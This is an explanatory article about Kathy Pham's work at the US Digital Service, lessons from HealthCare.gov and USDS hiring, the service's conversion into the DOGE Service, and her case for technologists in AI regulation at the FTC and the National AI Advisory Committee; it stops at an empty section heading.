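# Kathy Pham on the US Digital Service and technical expertise in government

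## What did Kathy Pham do at the US Digital Service?

Kathy Pham is an American computer scientist and product manager (someone who decides what software should do and for whom). She has worked at Google and IBM, teaches at Harvard, and has held several posts in the US government. The first was at the US Digital Service (USDS), a team of technologists that President Obama founded in August 2014 to help federal agencies fix and build their digital services. The Trump administration renamed it the US DOGE Service in January 2025. "Technologist" here is a broad term for engineers, designers, product managers, data scientists and others who build or assess technology for a living.

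Pham thinks governments should employ technical experts directly. In an exit interview with the U.S. Digital Service, which she left in March 2018, she gave two reasons. Federal agencies serve the public through software, so they need staff who know how to build it. They also make decisions about technology that affect the rest of society, including private companies, and she wanted people who understand the technology to advise on those decisions. Both reasons concern technical capacity, the field's term for a government's ability to build, buy, judge and regulate technology through its own staff. The federal government began to take technical capacity more seriously after a website failed.

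### The failure and repair of HealthCare.gov

People use HealthCare.gov to buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 if their state chose not to run its own marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), ran the project and hired contractors to build the site, which opened on October 1, 2013. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors about the launch. About 250,000 people were on the site at once, roughly five times the number expected. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to apply and choose a plan that day.

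Heavy traffic caused only part of the trouble. Every visitor had to pass through a single system for creating accounts, and the company that built it told the inspectors it had not known this and had planned for too few users. One CMS official compared it to "a small, one-lane onramp to a major highway." The code behind it had worse faults, which engineers could not see properly until they had fixed the account system. The inspectors traced these problems to management. Nobody was clearly in charge, late policy decisions used up the time for building, and CMS leaders resisted bad news. CMS had also agreed to pay its main contractor, CGI Federal, its costs plus a fixed fee, so the government paid for correcting defects too. The estimated value of that contract rose from $58 million to $207 million by early 2014, partly because requirements changed.

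The repair took about two months. In late October HHS appointed a new manager, and the government's chief technology officer recruited an ad hoc team of engineers and executives from technology firms. They found no tool for checking whether the site was up, and one of them recalled that for a while they learned of outages from CNN. Working with CMS and the contractors, they installed monitoring and fixed the existing code, because starting again would have taken too long. They also moved the scattered command centers into one place, where policy staff worked beside engineers and tasks went to whoever had the right skills, regardless of employer. CMS hired one contractor to coordinate the others, a job it had been trying to do itself. The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and over 90 percent by the end of the month. By the end of the first enrollment period, 5.4 million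 people had selected a plan through the federal marketplace.

Accounts differ on how much of this the outsiders achieved. The U.S. Digital Service's *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016), written for Congress, presents the turnaround as proof of what small teams of gifted engineers can do in government. It also credits the rescuers with helping eight million Americans sign up, though by its own breakdown only 5.3 million of them used HealthCare.gov. The inspectors gave at least as much weight to the reorganization, and to CMS and contractor staff who were willing to open their work to strangers. One CMS official told them that the agency had needed "an organizational surge", not a technological one. That probably goes too far, given the state of the code. But if the official was even partly right, hiring engineers would have achieved little unless somebody also gave them authority and put them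 in the same room as the policy staff.

### From rescue team to Digital Service

In August 2014 the White House set up USDS to try the same approach on other projects. Its first administrator was Mikey Dickerson, a site reliability engineer (a specialist in keeping large systems running) who had worked on the rescue. In its own origin story, USDS dates the idea to 2012 and says the failed launch created the opening for it. The founders planned to hire ten people for three priorities: immigration, veterans' benefits and HealthCare.gov. When they put an application form online in January 2015, they worried that fewer than ten people would apply, but a thousand did.

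Recruits came from other sectors for a fixed stint in government, usually a few years, known as term-limited service. They worked alongside career staff, the civil servants who remain when presidents and their political appointees leave. The hope was that the newcomers would bring current engineering practice and the career staff would bring knowledge of the programs and the people who use them. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reported that USDS had roughly 100 employees in November 2015. By the end of 2016, USDS had recruited more than 200 people for its headquarters and for teams inside the agencies.

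Even at that size, USDS could not have built the government's software, and it did not try to. Contractors deliver most federal digital services, and USDS usually came in to help a large purchase succeed or to rescue one that was failing. In *Digital Service Programs* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed USDS's early work and counted 13 projects at 11 agencies. USDS mostly consulted on these projects, checking quality, finding the causes of problems and recommending remedies, but it also did some software engineering.

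An engagement typically began with a discovery sprint. Pham and Emily Tavoulareas, another founding member, described the practice to Moynihan in *Revisiting the Origins of Civic Tech*. A small team spent about two weeks observing the work firsthand, with the civil servants and members of the public who depended on it, before proposing anything. If the agency wanted to continue, some of the team stayed to work alongside its engineers and those of its contractors.

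A project at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows the sequence. In May 2015 the IRS shut down an online tool for viewing tax records because thieves had been getting in with personal data stolen elsewhere. USDS finished a discovery sprint there in October, and three of its staff then helped the agency design a stricter identity check. They tested it on small groups of real users and cut the error rate to a quarter before the full launch in June 2016. The check took 12 minutes on average, while records sent by mail took five to ten days to arrive.

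USDS also worked on procurement, which is how a government chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. Agencies commonly wrote out every requirement for a system before anyone had designed or tested any part of it, then signed a contract that made changes difficult. USDS pushed them to buy software in smaller pieces and revise it as users tried it. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, the USDS team gave bidders a coding exercise so that the department could judge them on working software as well as written proposals. Under the resulting contract, the project team was due to grow to 30 people, including nine of the government's own technologists.

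This work came with little formal power over the agencies. Dickerson told a House hearing in June 2016 that USDS did best with small teams on high-priority projects, supportive agency leaders and close integration with existing contractors, according to Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016). The relationship between an agency's digital team and its chief information officer, who was legally responsible for its technology, was often unclear. GAO found that only one of the four agencies it examined had settled the matter. The managers who had worked with USDS on the 13 projects were "very satisfied" with six and "moderately satisfied" with three, while four managers gave no answer.

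### Pham's recruitment and her projects

Pham joined in late 2014, about a year after the rescue, and had no part in it. In her exit interview with the U.S. Digital Service, she said she sat on the floor with Dickerson at the Grace Hopper conference, a large annual gathering of women in computing, while he pitched the idea of a technology startup inside the White House. She was working on Google Search at the time, and had earlier worked on Google's health team and built data warehouses with doctors at IBM. She said she had always been interested in public service and thought she would take a short sabbatical, but she stayed three and a half years. USDS had about 12 people when she moved to Washington, so her later biographies are fair in calling her a "founding member," even though she arrived some months after the founding.

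Pham's best-documented work at the US Digital Service was on veterans' health care. The White House's *Meet Kathy Pham, a Guest of the First Lady* (2015), published when she attended that January's State of the Union address, describes her as working to improve health IT and widen veterans' access to benefits. By October 2015, the Digital Service's website listed her as a "health data expert" at headquarters, on the team improving veterans' access to health care. Pham explained there that she chose to work on the VA's health systems because she had been a patient advocate for her mother, who had leukemia, and because her brother was a captain in the Marine Corps.

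The team's results for veterans are better documented than Pham's part in them. The VA's online application for health care had been a PDF form that opened properly in only one web browser, and about 70 percent of visitors saw an error message. In June 2016 the VA's digital service team replaced it with an ordinary web form, designed with feedback from veterans, and online applications rose from 62 a day to more than 500. The same team wrote a script that found 2,172 benefits appeals that had stalled because someone had filed them under the wrong category. When the U.S. Digital Service reported these results to Congress, it credited the VA's team as a whole. Pham worked from headquarters, and she may have contributed a good deal to the new form or very little. In her exit interview she spoke only of "laying the foundation" for later health care work, without naming a project.

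Pham's work with the Department of Defense is even harder to establish. Secondary accounts say she worked with the department and on two federal health programs, the Precision Medicine Initiative and the Cancer Moonshot, but she mentioned none of the three in her exit interview. USDS did have a team at the Pentagon, though there is no good reason to credit Pham with its work. In 2016 that team ran the federal government's first "bug bounty," a program that pays outside hackers for the security flaws they report. It led to the repair of 138 flaws for $150,000, while the department estimated that a conventional audit would have cost $1 million.

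Pham said more about hiring. She told the U.S. Digital Service she was proud "of us for building a tech team within the federal government," and credited Jennifer Anastasoff with leading recruitment from the start. Federal hiring was slow, and its usual methods were poor at telling good engineers from bad ones. USDS had working engineers, designers and product managers assess candidates in their own fields. Between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016, it cut the time from application to conditional offer from 55 days to 34, and the security check that followed from 67 days to 20. Pham was on the staff throughout, but it is again impossible to say how much of the improvement was her doing.

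She also said she helped work out the charters that USDS used to set up digital teams inside agencies. Six agencies had signed one by the time of GAO's review. Her own account is the only source for her part in this organizational work, but it is plausible for an early member of a small headquarters staff.

### Her career since 2018

Pham left USDS in March 2018 for Harvard, where she began teaching a course on product management and society, and for a project with Mozilla to bring ethics into computer science degrees. She later returned to USDS. In April 2021, Civic Science Fellows' *Kathy Pham featured in U.S. Digital Services’ series highlighting “boomerang” USDSers* (2021) announced her blog post about serving there and coming back. A second stint would explain why her biographies list service under Obama, Trump and Biden, since she first left almost three years before Biden took office.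 It is unclear how long the second stint lasted.

Later in 2021 she became a deputy chief technology officer at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In 2023 she became the first executive director of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. She then returned to industry as a vice president for AI at Workday, a business software company.

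Harvard publishes two undated biographies of Pham that differ on her present job. The one from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet, describes her as "currently Head of AI at Revive," where she leads AI work across human resources, finance and health care. The Harvard Kennedy School biography lists Revive and Workday as past employers and says she is "today" the founder of Agents of Purpose, a lab concerned with what people should keep doing for themselves as AI improves. An undated conference profile, Mind the Product's *Kathy Pham*, lists both roles as current. The Kennedy School biography is probably the later of the two Harvard ones, because it includes more about the lab, including a book in progress. If so, she has left Revive and now runs Agents of Purpose while continuing to teach at Harvard.

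## What lessons does she draw from the US Digital Service?

Pham gives her fullest account of what she learned at USDS in an oral history she published with Emily Tavoulareas in 2025, and in an interview about it with Don Moynihan, who studies public administration. Tavoulareas co-founded the first USDS team inside an agency, at the VA. In the interview, the two women answered one question together and the others under their own names, so readers can tell Pham's views from Tavoulareas's.

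### The oral history

Pham and Tavoulareas thought the usual account of USDS, which starts with the HealthCare.gov crisis, left out years of earlier work, and their archive covers 2009 to 2015. They also worried that people who build new things in government move on to the next task before anyone records how they did it. They spent six years on the project, according to *The Story of the United States Digital Service*, published by the Shorenstein Center, the Harvard research center where Pham is a fellow. The Digital Government Hub's *United States Digital Service Origins* (2025) lists the archive's contents as interviews, a timeline, an analysis of lessons and biographies of the early leaders. The interview transcripts are complete, according to the Berkman Klein Center.

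The Shorenstein Center puts the number of interviews at over 40, the Berkman Klein Center and the Digital Government Hub at nearly 50, and Moynihan at 50. They are probably all describing the same collection.

The archive is a good source on what the founders intended and how they worked, but a weaker one on whether they succeeded. Two founding members chose and interviewed the participants, who were founders, early leaders and innovators inside agencies. They probably include few officials who found the newcomers a nuisance. The period covered also ends before USDS launched the veterans' health care form or the new IRS identity check, and much of the evidence on results dates from after that.

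### Pham's own lessons

Moynihan asked what lessons had come out of civic tech, the loose movement of technologists and designers who try to improve public services from inside and outside government. Pham first answered that "digital technology and public policy are entangled." A law may provide for veterans' health care or small-business loans, but people receive them through software, and if the software fails, the policy fails too. She gave the HealthCare.gov rescue as an example.

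If she is right, it is too late to call in engineers once a law and its budget are settled. Others in the field have the same complaint. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, held retrospectives with more than 100 people who had worked on government digital services. In *Sacred Cows*, an FAS essay on beliefs the field had stopped questioning, they objected that technologists usually arrived after others had made the important decisions. Their main exception was Direct File, a free online tax filing service at the IRS, because USDS staff built prototypes for it while officials were still working out the policy.

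Pham's other main lesson was to invest in talent. She said that "the right small group of individuals" in a large agency could connect its broken systems to its sense of public purpose. Between them, they would need expertise in design, engineering, product management, procurement, data science and running live systems. They need this breadth because a service may be slow because of a bad contract or a pointless rule, and an engineer working alone may not recognize either.

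Tavoulareas gave a longer list. She said that technology is "neither the problem nor the solution" and that procurement is at the root of many failures. Pham made neither claim, but her answers are compatible with both.

### Backing, discovery sprints and embedding

When Moynihan asked why USDS had succeeded, the two women answered jointly, first citing its small teams of specialists from different fields, who had support from the highest office in the organization. USDS staff called this support "air cover." It let a team work alongside people who rarely spoke to the leadership and then tell the leadership what those people knew.

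They also recommended starting each project with a discovery sprint. USDS names Pham and Kara DeFrias in its *Glossary and Other Resources* as co-editors of the internal guide to these sprints, which two colleagues later used as the basis for the public guide. Pham and DeFrias also wrote an article about discovery sprints.

USDS's *Conducting the Discovery Sprint* sets out a fairly strict procedure. The team leader books interviews in advance so that work can start on the first morning. The team talks to managers and then to the people nearest the work, such as engineers, contractors and call center operators. It watches members of the public use the service where it can. Every evening the members compare notes and change the next day's plan if needed. By the end of the first week they should have some explanations to test and have tried them out on senior officials. They spend the second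 week on a handful of findings and begin drafting a report. They should not fix anything during the sprint, because a team that starts building too early may build the wrong thing.

USDS illustrates the point with a hypothetical case in *About this guide*. An agency is slow to process paperwork for a benefit, and one of its offices is about to spend $6 million on new servers. The sprint team discovers that the staff who file the paperwork wait a week for a reply, then file it again in the hope of moving it to the top of the pile. The receiving office has begun processing requests in batches, three days a week. It is proud of the time this saves and cannot understand why it gets so many duplicates. Each office is doing its best, and new servers would probably help neither. The example is convenient for USDS, but it shows why Pham wants more than engineers on a team.

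Sprints could also go badly. In *When and How Sprints Can Fail*, USDS lists sponsors who were too junior, officials who changed partway through, and teams that could not get into the building. Even after a good sprint, the agency often took a month or two to act, and sometimes much longer, because it had to find money or hire people to fix the problems the sprint had identified.

For that reason, Pham and Tavoulareas also stressed embedding, in which USDS staff stayed on to work with the agency's own people. "More often than not, the technology was the easy part," they said. They thought trust between the two groups was essential. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists retrospectives mostly agreed, but some thought a team had to earn trust before it could do anything, while others thought trust came from doing the work together and that waiting for it could become an excuse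 for delay.

### How USDS hired

The last joint lesson was to invest in hiring early. USDS set up a dedicated talent team at its founding and described the results to Congress in 2016 in *Hiring Top Technical Talent from the Private Sector*.

Hiring began with recruiters, who held events and approached engineers and designers, including people who were not looking for a job. Candidates then filled in a short online application. Specialists in each candidate's field judged technical ability. The talent team also assessed how candidates worked with other people and, according to Pham and Tavoulareas, gave this equal importance. Those who passed received a conditional offer, then a final offer after a personnel security check. Headquarters ran the whole process, so teams inside agencies could draw on the same recruits and standards.

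USDS had shortened both waits by the third quarter of 2016 but was still missing its targets. The security check took 20 days against a target of 16, and a conditional offer took 34 days against a target of 15. USDS aimed to hire 200 people by the end of 2017 and had hired 196 by September 2016. Finalists rated the experience above 4.5 out of 5 on average, and USDS also surveyed those it rejected.

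Hiring may not have become much faster after 2016. In a later *Hiring FAQ*, USDS allowed 16 to 28 business days for a phone screening, a take-home technical test and interviews, and another two to seven for a tentative offer. The total was 18 to 35 days, so the slowest cases took about as long as the average in 2016.

These figures are among the best evidence for any of the founders' lessons, partly because USDS measured so little else. In its 2016 audit and later updates, GAO found that USDS had set performance measures for only one of its three general goals, hiring. It also pointed out that recruiting people is not an outcome for the public. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that housed USDS, replied in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would take no further action. The hiring method clearly brought people in quickly by federal standards, but the hiring figures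 don't show how much public services improved as a result.

### Outsiders and career staff

Pham wanted some of these recruits to serve only temporarily. In her exit interview with the U.S. Digital Service, she said it was "great to have folks rotate through" with the latest ideas from industry and combine them with public servants' knowledge of the people they served. Terms were flexible, ranging from three months to four years according to *Mobilizing Tech Talent* (2018) by Anastasoff and Smith, who had both run hiring at USDS.

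They also wanted outsiders because they believed federal skills were generations out of date. They inferred this from the age of the government's full-time information technology staff, of whom fewer than 3 percent were under 30 and 51 percent were 50 or older at the end of fiscal 2017. The inference is weak because age is a poor measure of what an engineer knows. Their account of cloud computing is better evidence. Before 2014, most agencies ran online services on local servers that could not handle sudden growth. USDS teams recommended commercial cloud services and helped agencies get them through security review. The teams kept in touch, so a method approved at one agency could be tried at the next.

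Pham also said that the outsiders had a lot to learn. She and her colleagues had arrived with a reputation as private sector technologists who would change how government used technology. When asked what advice she would give her earlier self, she said to "expect and prepare to learn so much" from long-term federal employees. The USDS sprint guide similarly says that the agency has "tremendous expertise" and that the visitors are probably not the first people to offer help.

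At the House hearing in June 2016, members of Congress questioned whether government could keep depending on engineers who came from industry for short rotations, Nextgov reported. Tavoulareas has given Moynihan the best argument for a time limit. She said that outsiders are useful because they do not share the institution's habits, and that those who stay too long pick them up. She admitted that this was uncomfortable to say while DOGE was doing so much damage. But with a time limit, knowledge leaves with each group unless career staff have had the time and authority to take over the work. Pham stayed three and a half years and later returned, so her own experience is weak support for short terms.

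### The difficulty of scaling up

The FAS retrospectives further challenge Pham's lessons. *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann, 2026), which reports the results, concluded that the field "has struggled to scale." Talented teams built good products and won over a few allies, but the rest of the agency usually carried on as before.

Hiring was a large part of the trouble. USDS and similar teams had relied on fixed terms, special salary arrangements and other exceptions to the normal rules. These brought engineers in quickly, but agencies hiring their own still had to follow those rules. Vinton wrote in *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, "We have hacked ourselves into government, but have not fixed the machine." The Federation of American Scientists' *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives,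 and Results* calls on Congress to make technologists as easy to hire as lawyers. By this standard, the talent team that Pham was so proud of solved the problem for USDS but for almost no one else.

Her faith in small groups also needs some qualification. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sending two to four people from USDS to transform an agency is "a gesture." Direct File needed a product team of 75, most of them government employees. A few people can still find out why a service is failing and get the right officials talking to each other, which is roughly what Pham claimed, but running the service for years afterward takes many more. FAS would also like agency leaders to understand technology themselves, so that they stop depending on outside specialists. This complicates the case for rotation, but it supports Pham's more basic claim that government needs its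 own expertise.

The retrospectives share some of the oral history's weaknesses. They were open to anyone who had worked in the field, and the participants were recalling their own projects. Vinton was also one of the architects of Direct File, which FAS presents as a model. Still, people who criticize work they spent years on are more believable on this point than founders who praise it.

### The change to the US DOGE Service

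President Trump renamed USDS on January 20, 2025, and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. Some staff were cautiously hopeful, since both groups wanted to bring private sector experience into government. The next day, DOGE representatives began questioning employees in 15-minute interviews, and several felt they had taken a loyalty test. USDS had more than 160 employees when Trump took office and 79 by March 14. The rest had resigned or lost their jobs, according to Scripps News' *Inside DOGE’s ‘hostile takeover’ of the US Digital Service*, which drew on interviews with seven current and former employees.

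Some agencies had come to depend on the people who left. Tavoulareas wrote in *DOGE Understands Something the US Policy Establishment Does Not* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) that the official in charge of information security for VA.gov was among those dismissed. USDS had embedded staff in important jobs at other departments, but the White House still controlled their employment.

The founders' advice about executive backing is hard to read the same way after Trump's order, which took the organization out of OMB and had its head report to the president's chief of staff. Tavoulareas told Moynihan that some people at USDS had wanted such a promotion during Obama's second term, but it served a different purpose under Trump. USDS had been able to work inside agencies because presidents supported it, and its founders had no plan that would have protected it from a president who did not.

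DOGE also offers a rough comparison for the other lessons, because it too sent small groups of technologists into agencies with the president's support. In Tavoulareas's account, DOGE overwhelmingly wanted engineers and developers, and it aimed at efficiency and lower costs, while USDS had aimed at better services. Itir Cole, a technologist who resigned from USDS, told Scripps News that the interviewers never asked about the results of her team's work. *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (Moynihan, 2026) cites a GAO report that found DOGE's claimed savings unsubstantiated. This evidence fits Pham's view that technical skill is not enough without the knowledge of career staff, but it does not prove that view, because DOGE had different goals and Moynihan has been a critic of DOGE from the start.

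The episode also points to a risk that Pham did not raise in either interview. People who rotate in from industry may have a financial interest in the decisions they influence. In August 2026, GAO reported that it could not verify whether every DOGE employee had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*). USDS also recruited from technology companies, so a future digital service would need to be able to show that its own staff had taken these steps.

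Moynihan writes that DOGE's temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, and that the permanent US DOGE Service appears to be inactive. Term-limited service continues through the government's two-year Tech Force program. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that the program had taken on about 500 engineers by November 2026. That is more than twice as many people as USDS had hired by late 2016, though headcount alone is little indication of whether the engineers will work in the way Pham recommends.

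### Pham's advice to displaced technologists

Pham responded to the loss of USDS by pointing to other places to do the work. She told Moynihan that state and local governments had become "a landing place" for technologists who had left federal service or been forced out. Others could join a nonprofit, a think tank or a government contractor. She also said the movement needed "as many different versions as possible," because some would survive political change better than others. This is a sensible argument for spreading technologists across many organizations, since no president can close every state and city team.

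The prospects in the states are mixed. State and local officials told the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) project that they were investing heavily in digital teams, often with excellent results, and Vinton singles out Colorado as a leader. But FAS also found that most states and cities lack the resources to provide good digital services. They struggle to recruit and keep technologists because of rigid hiring rules, limited pay and few chances for advancement. Pham gave no figures for how many former federal staff had found such jobs.

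Her answer also does not solve the federal government's own problem. A state can improve its own benefits system, but it cannot repair the systems at the VA or the IRS. An engineer who moves to a contractor may still do useful public work, but the government no longer has that expertise on its own staff, and having it there was the point of Pham's original argument. She did not explain how a future federal team could survive a hostile administration. FAS suggests organizing teams around lasting services, such as passport renewal, because a new leader is less likely to disband a team whose service must continue. That might help, but FAS's best example of such a team was Direct File, and Vinton now counts simpler tax filing among the services the government has dismantled or is dismantling.

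## Why does she want technologists involved in regulating AI?

In her exit interview with the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), Pham gave two reasons for government to employ technologists. They can build public services, and government decisions about technology affect all of society. Building services made up most of the USDS team's work, but her case for involving technologists in regulation is based on the second reason. She was talking about technology in general and did not mention AI. She came to AI policy later, through her jobs at the FTC, NAIAC and Workday.

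### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, her reasoning is roughly this:

1. The government makes decisions about technology that affect everyone, including private companies.
2. It cannot make those decisions well unless somebody involved understands how the technology works.
3. Policy officials often lack that understanding, and technologists often know too little about law and public service.
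4. The two groups fill these gaps best when they work together inside government.

So the government should have technologists on its own staff.

Pham came closest to stating the first and third premises outright. She had moved from the Bay Area, "the hub for technology," to Washington, "the hub for politics." She thought both did great things but had "gaps in their understanding," and she did not propose handing policy over to engineers. People were using tech companies' tools in ways the makers had not intended, she said, and many engineers, "including myself, did not think about these issues."

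The second premise is true of only some decisions. Congress can forbid employers to discriminate against disabled applicants without knowing how hiring software works, but someone has to understand a particular program to find out whether it discriminates. Technical knowledge therefore matters most when officials write detailed rules and enforce them.

Pham defended the fourth premise least. An agency could hire consultants or ask academics or the companies themselves instead of employing technologists. The FTC has explained why it wants its own technologists in more detail than she has.

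### What technologists do at the FTC

The FTC polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," and has long needed expert help to do so. In the 1930s, when radio spread false advertising across the country, its staff asked advertisers for scripts, product samples and formulas, then consulted the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service. One company had claimed that its heating pad's magnetic field could cure rheumatism. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, a post announcing the agency's new Office of Technology in February 2023, recounted this history and argued that finding experts one case at a time was no longer enough because so many of the FTC's cases now involved technology.

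Stephanie Nguyen, then the FTC's chief technology officer, described the work in Marketplace's *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023). Technologists help the agency's lawyers draft civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. If the FTC is looking into a company that sets prices by algorithm, for example, the technologists know to ask for the model's inputs, variables and parameters. They then help the lawyers understand what the company sends. A lawyer who asked only for "the algorithm" might receive thousands of files and still not know why one customer paid more than another.

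Technologists also check whether an AI product does what its maker advertises, and they help write remedies that a company can't easily evade. The FTC cites its case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company whose security failures exposed the data of 2.5 million people. Its remedies in such cases included login protection that resists phishing and a published schedule for how long the company may keep data. An order that only required better security would have been much harder to enforce. The office's staff later contributed to FTC studies of large AI partnerships and of "surveillance pricing," the use of personal data to set prices.

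These are the agency's own descriptions, and they don't compare cases with and without technologists. The FTC also brought technical cases before the office existed. In 2022 it reached a $3 million settlement with Credit Karma, which it accused of luring people into applying for credit cards that many could never get. The company had allegedly used A/B testing, which means showing users different versions of a page to see which works best. But several FTC divisions already employed technologists, so this case does not show that lawyers could have handled it without them.

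### Pham's part at the FTC

Georgia Tech's profile *Kathy Pham, B.S. CS '07, M.S. CS '09*, written while she was the FTC's deputy chief technology officer, also lists her as a "Digital Service Expert" at USDS, so her second stint there probably overlapped with her time at the FTC. The Harvard Kennedy School gives her full FTC title as first deputy chief technology officer of product and engineering.

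Nguyen, who had also worked at USDS, became acting chief technologist in October 2021 and took the post permanently a year later. Nguyen's FTC biography says that she "spearheaded and launched" the Office of Technology. On her own website, Pham writes that "our team created" it, which fits the FTC's account. She made a stronger claim in All Tech Is Human's *Kathy Pham profile interview*, listing "building the first Office of Technology at the FTC" among her career steps. Most likely, Nguyen led the effort and Pham contributed as a deputy. The launch post does not name Pham, though it thanks current and former FTC technologists as a group. In these accounts, Pham does not identify any investigation she worked on.

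### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress provided for NAIAC in a 2020 law to advise the president and the White House office that coordinated AI policy. The Department of Commerce appointed its members, who came from companies, universities and civil society, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) administered it. The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, said in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023) that all 26 members served as individuals and not for their employers. The committee could only advise, and by June 2024 it had interviewed more than 70 experts and issued 18 sets of recommendations (NIST, 2024).

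Pham was the committee's executive director, not one of its members, and she has said little about what the job involved. In a later interview she spoke of "pulling together so many of these different groups," which suggests she organized the committee's work and left the conclusions to its members. She had moved to Workday by the fall of 2023, so she held the job for less than a year.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee published its first report, the *NAIAC Year 1 Report*, in May 2023. The report thanks Pham, without giving her a title, among the people whose support made the work possible. She was evidently helping the committee by then, but she may not yet have been its executive director. The report presents the consensus of the committee's members, so its findings are not evidence of what Pham thought.

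The committee's findings support her case. It found an "acute digital talent shortage" in the federal government, including too few people who understood AI's technical, social and policy aspects. It blamed low pay, slow hiring, slow security clearances and a lack of training for existing staff. It praised USDS and similar programs but concluded that they "cannot supply talent at the scale needed." Among other remedies, it proposed a new university, modeled on the military academies, with a first class of 500 students who would each owe the government five years of service.

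The report also looked at enforcement. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division listed one attorney under its program for civil rights and AI, and had asked for 24 full-time employees, 15 of them attorneys. Its investigators often could not see what data a company's AI tool used, how the tool handled race or sex, or how its results differed between groups. The National Artificial Intelligance Advisory Committee suggested bringing in technologists through fellowships and secondments. It also wanted the government to consider whether the division needed more power to demand documents. Pham's argument does not address that power, but without a company's records, a technologist will not learn much more about its software than a lawyer would.

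### Her case from inside a company

In May 2024, while at Workday, Pham complained in Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task* about two extremes: people who want AI in everything because they think it will solve every problem, and people who don't want it at all because they think it will cause so many problems. She thought both groups would do better to ask what the technology is good at. She said a spreadsheet or a simple database query is sometimes enough.

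She said Workday sorts possible uses of AI into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, with a scheme based partly on NIST's. Scanning a receipt for an expense claim is low risk, because someone can correct a mistake. Anything that affects a person's pay is high risk, so the company does extra engineering and privacy checks. She also said Workday had decided not to sell workplace surveillance technology. Classifying AI by use is more useful to a regulator than a general view for or against it, because the same model can be harmless for one task and dangerous for another.

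Pham said that legislation moved more slowly than executive action and that the United States had work to do on regulation. She said the country needed people to "come to the table to help our government understand the technology," so that laws and guidance would be "rooted in some level of practice." She added that Workday had a team working with lawmakers.

This proposal differs from the one she made on leaving USDS, when she wanted technologists inside government. Now she was an executive inviting companies like hers to advise the government. Tech Brew noted at the time that a growing number of laws addressed AI in hiring, one of Workday's main businesses. Companies know things about their products that officials need to hear, and Pham may well have wanted both kinds of help. But an agency needs its own experts to judge which parts of a company's advice are sound and which just suit the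 company.

In her interview, Pham said that at Workday "it's always the human or the company" that makes the final hiring decision. A regulator looking at any such system would also want to know what the software does before that decision. If software picks ten candidates from a thousand and a manager chooses among the ten, a person has made the final decision, but the software has already eliminated nearly everyone. Someone who doesn't work for the vendor should examine how it made that selection.

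In 2025, Pham told All Tech Is Human that the biggest barrier to responsible technology was "the language gap between disciplines." The remark resembles what she had said about Washington and the Bay Area, but she was speaking about the field generally, not about government. Her example was a company's ethics specialists who could not turn their concerns into something engineers could build, and she recommended placing such specialists in product teams.

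### The risk of industry influence

Many of the technologists a regulator might hire have worked for the companies it regulates, and many will go back. They may go easy on a possible future employer, or take inside knowledge with them when they leave. Even honest ones may see a problem the way their old colleagues do, and disclosure forms won't reveal that.

Critics raised a version of this worry about USDS in April 2016. The Tech Transparency Project's *US Digital Service* counted at least 13 former Google employees there, including Pham, perhaps one in eight of the staff. Megan Smith, then the government's chief technology officer, was also a former Google executive and had praised short "tours of duty" from industry. The project suggested that staff might return to Google with knowledge and contacts that would help the company win large government contracts.

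It didn't show that this had happened. It named no contract that Google won this way and no USDS employee who had favored the company. It also cited a news report that HealthCare.gov was sending visitors' data to firms including Google's advertising business, but did not connect this to anyone at USDS. Pham does not fit the prediction, since she left USDS for Harvard, not Google.

Her move to the software company Workday is a better example for the critics. She was executive director of NAIAC, which advised the president on AI, while Workday's co-president, Sayan Chakraborty, was a member, and she left within a year to work for Workday. She told Tech Brew that his "practical, honest approach" to AI had been refreshing and was part of what drew her to the company. There is no sign that she did Workday any favors, and NAIAC had no authority over it. The same move from an enforcement agency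 would be more troubling, because such an agency decides whom to investigate.

Excluding people from industry would not remove its influence, however, because an agency without technologists has to rely on what companies tell it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in 2023 that nobody in government could "get it right" on AI and that no one outside the industry could understand what was possible. If officials believed him, they would have to let companies write their own rules. In a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator that year, Sitaraman and Eyre replied that the government already employed people who understood AI, but far too few. They wanted agencies to hire more for almost the same two reasons as Pham, to use AI and to apply existing law to it. They thank Erie Meyer, one of the USDS colleagues Pham most admired, for comments, so they are not wholly independent of Pham's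 circle, though this doesn't affect whether their argument is right.

I think this reply succeeds only if the agency also limits conflicts of interest.

Technologists should stay out of cases involving their former employers, sell any shares in the companies they oversee, and wait before joining a company they have investigated. A core of permanent staff would also help, because an agency that relies on short stints will always have some people who are about to look for their next job. NAIAC raised the idea of a reserve corps whose members would work for the government for up to 38 days a year. This would make conflicts of interest harder to prevent, because most members would presumably work for someone else the rest of the year.

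### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

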